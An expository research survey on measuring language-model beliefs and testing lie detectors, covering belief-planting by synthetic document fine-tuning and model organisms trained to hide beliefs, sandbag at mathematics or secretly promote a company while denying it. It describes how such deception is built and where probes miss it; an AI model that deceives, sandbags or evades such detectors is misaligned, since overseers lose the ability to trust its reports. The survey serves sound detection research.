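Offering a bet may change the belief it is meant to measure. In their study of training, Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for probabilities with and without payoffs in the prompt. The models' stated beliefs shifted when payoffs appeared, even though the evidence was the same, and their actions often contradicted the beliefs they had just stated. Fine-tuning each model on its original probabilities and the actions they implied made it substantially more coherent, often in unfamiliar domains too. After this training, agreement between choices and stated beliefs is weaker evidence that either reflects a belief the model already had, because the researchers trained the model to make them agree.

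A model's choices and statements may also both reflect something other than belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models a question and had them rate their confidence in their answer. A later prompt let them either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that didn't reason before answering, confidence on a verbal scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For the calibrated probability of the answer's token, the difference was only 0.02.

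Kumaran points out that a model that withheld its low-confidence answers could produce the same gap. But after Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the model's choices, though it hardly predicted correctness. This remainder may reflect a willingness to commit to an answer rather than a belief about whether the answer is true. The experiment doesn't rule out that it is a poorly founded belief, since beliefs don't have to be accurate.

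Role-play is another problem because it can change a probe's scores. Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but scored them above harmless ones when Gemma was told to play an evil character. Similarly, a probe calibrated on bets that a model makes while playing Aristotle might measure Aristotle's beliefs. Strategic behaviour is harder to notice, because if a model states a false probability and consistently acts on it to mislead its examiners, all 16 answers will be consistent with that false probability.

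Even an honest model may fail to use information it has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and trained probes to predict that strategy from the models' activations. The best response to the probe's prediction would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. A probe calibrated on the model's choices would probably miss much of this information. It is less clear whether the information counts as a belief. A simple predictor that saw only the game's history estimated the strategy almost as well as the probe did. Pushing the activations towards a different strategy moved the model's play in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, the model seems to rely on this information only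 weakly.

A probe that only reproduces the model's behaviour can still be useful, since reading activations once takes less compute than asking 16 questions. But it can't expose a lie, because that requires the probe to disagree with what the model says and does. Researchers could try to get around this by collecting choices where the model has no reason to mislead anyone, then using the probe where it might. But those choices may not distinguish a probe that reads the model's belief from one that predicts its next action, and only the first would be useful when the model lies. Easy cases likewise don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

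## Models trained to hold known beliefs

Researchers can try to set a model's beliefs in advance by training it to hold a false one, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, and then check whether a probe reports it. A probe calibrated to the truth should score this statement near 0, while one that reads the model's beliefs should score it near 1. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained trait a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology experiments. Training may teach a model to repeat a claim without believing it, in which case researchers would mislabel its belief.

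### Planting a fact with invented documents

The most successful method so far is synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that world might contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises examples of them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict the text. The documents contain no instructions about how to answer questions, so a model that later uses the claim in conversation has carried it over from the training text.

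They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and some changed the details of earlier events. The rest were subtle technical errors or claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model believed planted facts by giving it tasks where the facts mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The model held on to most planted facts, but gave up the ones that contradicted basic science more easily. Stating a false fact in the prompt also changed how the model did practical tasks, but the model often gave the fact up when challenged.

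Some models believed a planted fact in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A single belief label for that model would be wrong in one of the two settings.

### What truth probes could tell apart

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted facts. For most facts planted with documents, the probes classed the false version as true and the real one as false. The probes did the same for most facts stated only in the prompt. In the second case, they were either detecting a temporary belief that the model abandoned under pressure or responding to what the prompt said.

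In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59, using truth labels, and tested it on the one left out. The probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

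This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe caught. A person can believe something and still remember that it came from an unusual source. The planted true facts helped to stop the probe from succeeding just by recognising invented documents, but other differences remained. Part of the probe responded to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios, which fits disbelief somewhat better. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also studied models trained on false documents, on subjects including cake baking and Roman concrete, and found clear traces of that training in the differences between activations before and after finetuning.

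The falsehoods the probe missed are not clear cases of belief either. Nothing the model had learned earlier contradicted the claims about later events, and it often treated them as plausible before it was trained on them.

### Do model organisms believe what they deny?

Testing a lie detector requires a different kind of model organism, one that says something it believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. Training may instead have led it to believe the claim, or to produce the words automatically.

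*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs their makers assigned to them. In three families, the makers had checked only behaviour. One family was meant to underperform deliberately (known as sandbagging), but its makers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." The best evidence came from models trained to hold a secret belief about the user's gender. Even among these, a model trained to assume that the user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

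Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely reported having four hidden habits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained their own organisms on those two Qwen models. They wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, such as "You know that the user is female", and told the model to think about this openly in its reasoning but deny it in its answers. They collected its responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model edit them for consistency, and trained the original model on the edited responses without the instructions. Seven hidden behaviours on two models would have given 14 organisms, but one did not lie consistently, which left 13.

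When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, one organism reasoned that the user was female and wrote "contente", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the gender and then denied knowing it. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. The organisms had learned this reasoning from examples and might have been reciting it, so the researchers also tested them on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was merely relevant. The gender organisms built from the older Qwen model used the belief in 60% of cases, and those built from the newer one used it in 78%. Organisms trained to underperform at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

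### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first was a judge, a separate language model that read the reasoning and the answer. The second was a probe, developed by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, that averaged its score over the words of the answer. The third was a probe that read the activations when the model answered the question "Did you lie in the last message?" The fourth used only the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions.

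They first tested the detectors on 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, that they had prompted to lie about trivia the models knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But some of the models may have believed what they said, because a prompt can change a model's beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a competitor's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini that it wasn't. Gemini nearly always dropped less plausible roles when told to stop.

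Lies were much harder to detect in the trained organisms. The table gives medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers trained each detector afresh on each organism, so the drift of frozen probes described earlier doesn't explain the results.

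| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had discarded every lie whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief. On prompted lies by four older Llama and Gemma models that write no separate reasoning, the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60.

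To test whether the training caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions about the user's gender without training it on them. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its decline.

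### A threshold in the wrong place

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 on the trained organisms is well above chance, but its balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely above it. The researchers set each threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests would count as lies. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at that AUROC. So a misplaced threshold could explain about half of the fall in balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52, and the probe's poorer ranking of lies above honest answers could explain the rest.

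The way the threshold was set had already inflated the probe's best-known result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They described averaging its scores over each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceeded it. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. When they followed the written description, the detection rate on a set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

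Pooling can make a threshold too low because it gives long responses more weight. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary responses have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and the other three have five high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens make up less than 0.1% of the total, so the threshold falls among the low scores. All three short responses exceed it, and the false-alarm rate is at least 3% instead of 1%.

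The correction changed only the cut-off and left the probe and its ranking the same. Such cut-offs are fragile because they depend on a few extreme cases. With 1,000 honest responses, only ten lie above a threshold set at a 1% false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives another example. Its probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe also shows that good detection can have little to do with belief. It used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed Gemini's transcripts, so it had no access to Gemini's internal state.

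### Verifying a belief requires a belief detector

Smith and colleagues had hoped that planting beliefs would supply reliable labels, but concluded that it mostly replaces the problem of identifying a model's beliefs with that of checking whether the planted ones took hold. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and the same outputs can come from a belief, a role or a reflex. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Checking for a planted belief requires the same methods as finding any other belief, such as questioning the model in several contexts or examining its activations.

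Testing a lie detector requires proven lies, but proving that a model lied requires showing what it believes, which is itself lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. It limits the test to lies that some existing method can expose.

Testing a detector only on lies that can be verified from the model's reasoning can make it look much better than it is. Suppose a trained model tells 100 lies and reveals its belief in its reasoning for 60 of them. A detector catches 54 of those 60, but only 8 of the other 40. Researchers who keep only the 60 verified lies will report a detection rate of 90%, although the rate across all 100 is 62%. Smith and colleagues raise the related problem that labels taken from written reasoning count as honest any lie the model doesn't write about.

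The test is less circular if researchers verify the belief in one conversation and test the detector in another. The French translation reveals the organism's assumption about the user in a setting that gives no reason to hide it, and the detector is then tested on the later denial. This works if the belief stays the same in both conversations, but the Gemini example shows that it may not. Even then, a belief that shows in translations may also be unusually easy to find in activations, which Cooney and colleagues list as an open question.

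### A better probe and a disputed organism

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, argue that the earlier probes were too simple and had too little training data. They trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts whose text shows whether the last answer is a lie. Their most flexible probe reads six layers across the whole last exchange. On seven of the institute's organisms, it had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe.

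That is a large improvement, but the activations came from transcripts that included the organisms' reasoning, where the hidden belief appears in words. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning, added an eighth organism and asked each one "Did you respond truthfully?", the probe's median AUROC was 0.91, and it caught a median of 40% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. Comparing each organism's probabilities of answering "no" and "yes" to that question did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies caught.

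The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms at mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.63 and it caught only 5% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may be right, because in that context the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal. A second tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, caught only 6% of the same lies. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism deliberately getting a mathematics question wrong.

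Yet this organism had passed the institute's check more convincingly than the gender organisms had, and Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal. The model's written reasoning and its activations indicate different beliefs, and no third record can show which it holds. If researchers may excuse every miss by saying that the model didn't hold the belief, no organism can provide evidence against the probe. The improved score is also ambiguous because the lies in that test followed visible misbehaviour and the honest answers did not, so the probe may have detected the misbehaviour.

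Their own model organism is a better control. It secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users whom the system prompt marks as enterprise customers, and behaves normally with free users. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal, so whether the same denial is a lie depends on one line of the prompt. At a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of the denials to free users. A probe that responded only to the wording of the denial couldn't distinguish the two. This probe might still be detecting that the promotional behaviour is switched on, rather than a belief about it.

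### Planting beliefs through the prompt

A calibration test needs many facts, and fine-tuning a new model for each one is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on invented documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact between the markers. They then put new facts between the markers and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from.

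On simple questions, this "belief rate" was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary document training. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without mentioning the prompt, so it seems mostly to have been following instructions.

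Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the smaller model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate but made the rate harder to trust, because the model may only have learned not to mention its source. As a separate check, they translated the model's middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When the prompt contained a false fact, these words appeared strongly in the original model, but in the trained models they appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts. This supports the behavioural results, but the check is also a belief detector that nobody has validated independently.

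### What a graded test would need

The lie-detection tests check only whether a score falls on the right side of a threshold. Researchers need planted beliefs of intermediate strength to check whether a belief probe's score of 0.7 corresponds to a degree of belief of 0.7.

One option is to vary the number of documents about each fact. In a small experiment by Sutradhar and Roger, the belief rate on new facts rose from 0.21 with one training document per fact to 0.32 with 500. But a rate of 0.32 could mean that the model firmly believed about a third of the facts, or that it half-believed all of them and acted on each about a third of the time. A probe should give very different numbers in these two cases.

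Researchers could instead teach a model a probability. For example, they might train it on documents about an invented disease from which 70% of patients recover, then ask whether a new patient will recover. A reasonable model that had absorbed the documents would be 70% confident that the patient will. Real models may not respond this way. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence had no reliable effect on models' confidence. So researchers would also need to check the model's degree of belief, perhaps with the bets described in the previous section.

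The strengths of the planted beliefs must also differ from how often the claims are true, or a probe that tracks the truth of the claims would give the same numbers as one that tracks the model's beliefs. The training documents for each strength would need to be similar in number and style, or the probe could learn to detect differences in the training instead of differences in belief. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses a similar control, pairing one question with different selections of evidence so that only the evidence can explain a change in the model's success.

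Planting beliefs through the prompt could make such a test practical, because one model could take on hundreds of claims at each strength. But Sutradhar and Roger planted only outright claims, so it is still unknown whether a model told that a claim has a 70% chance of being true would believe it to degree 0.7.
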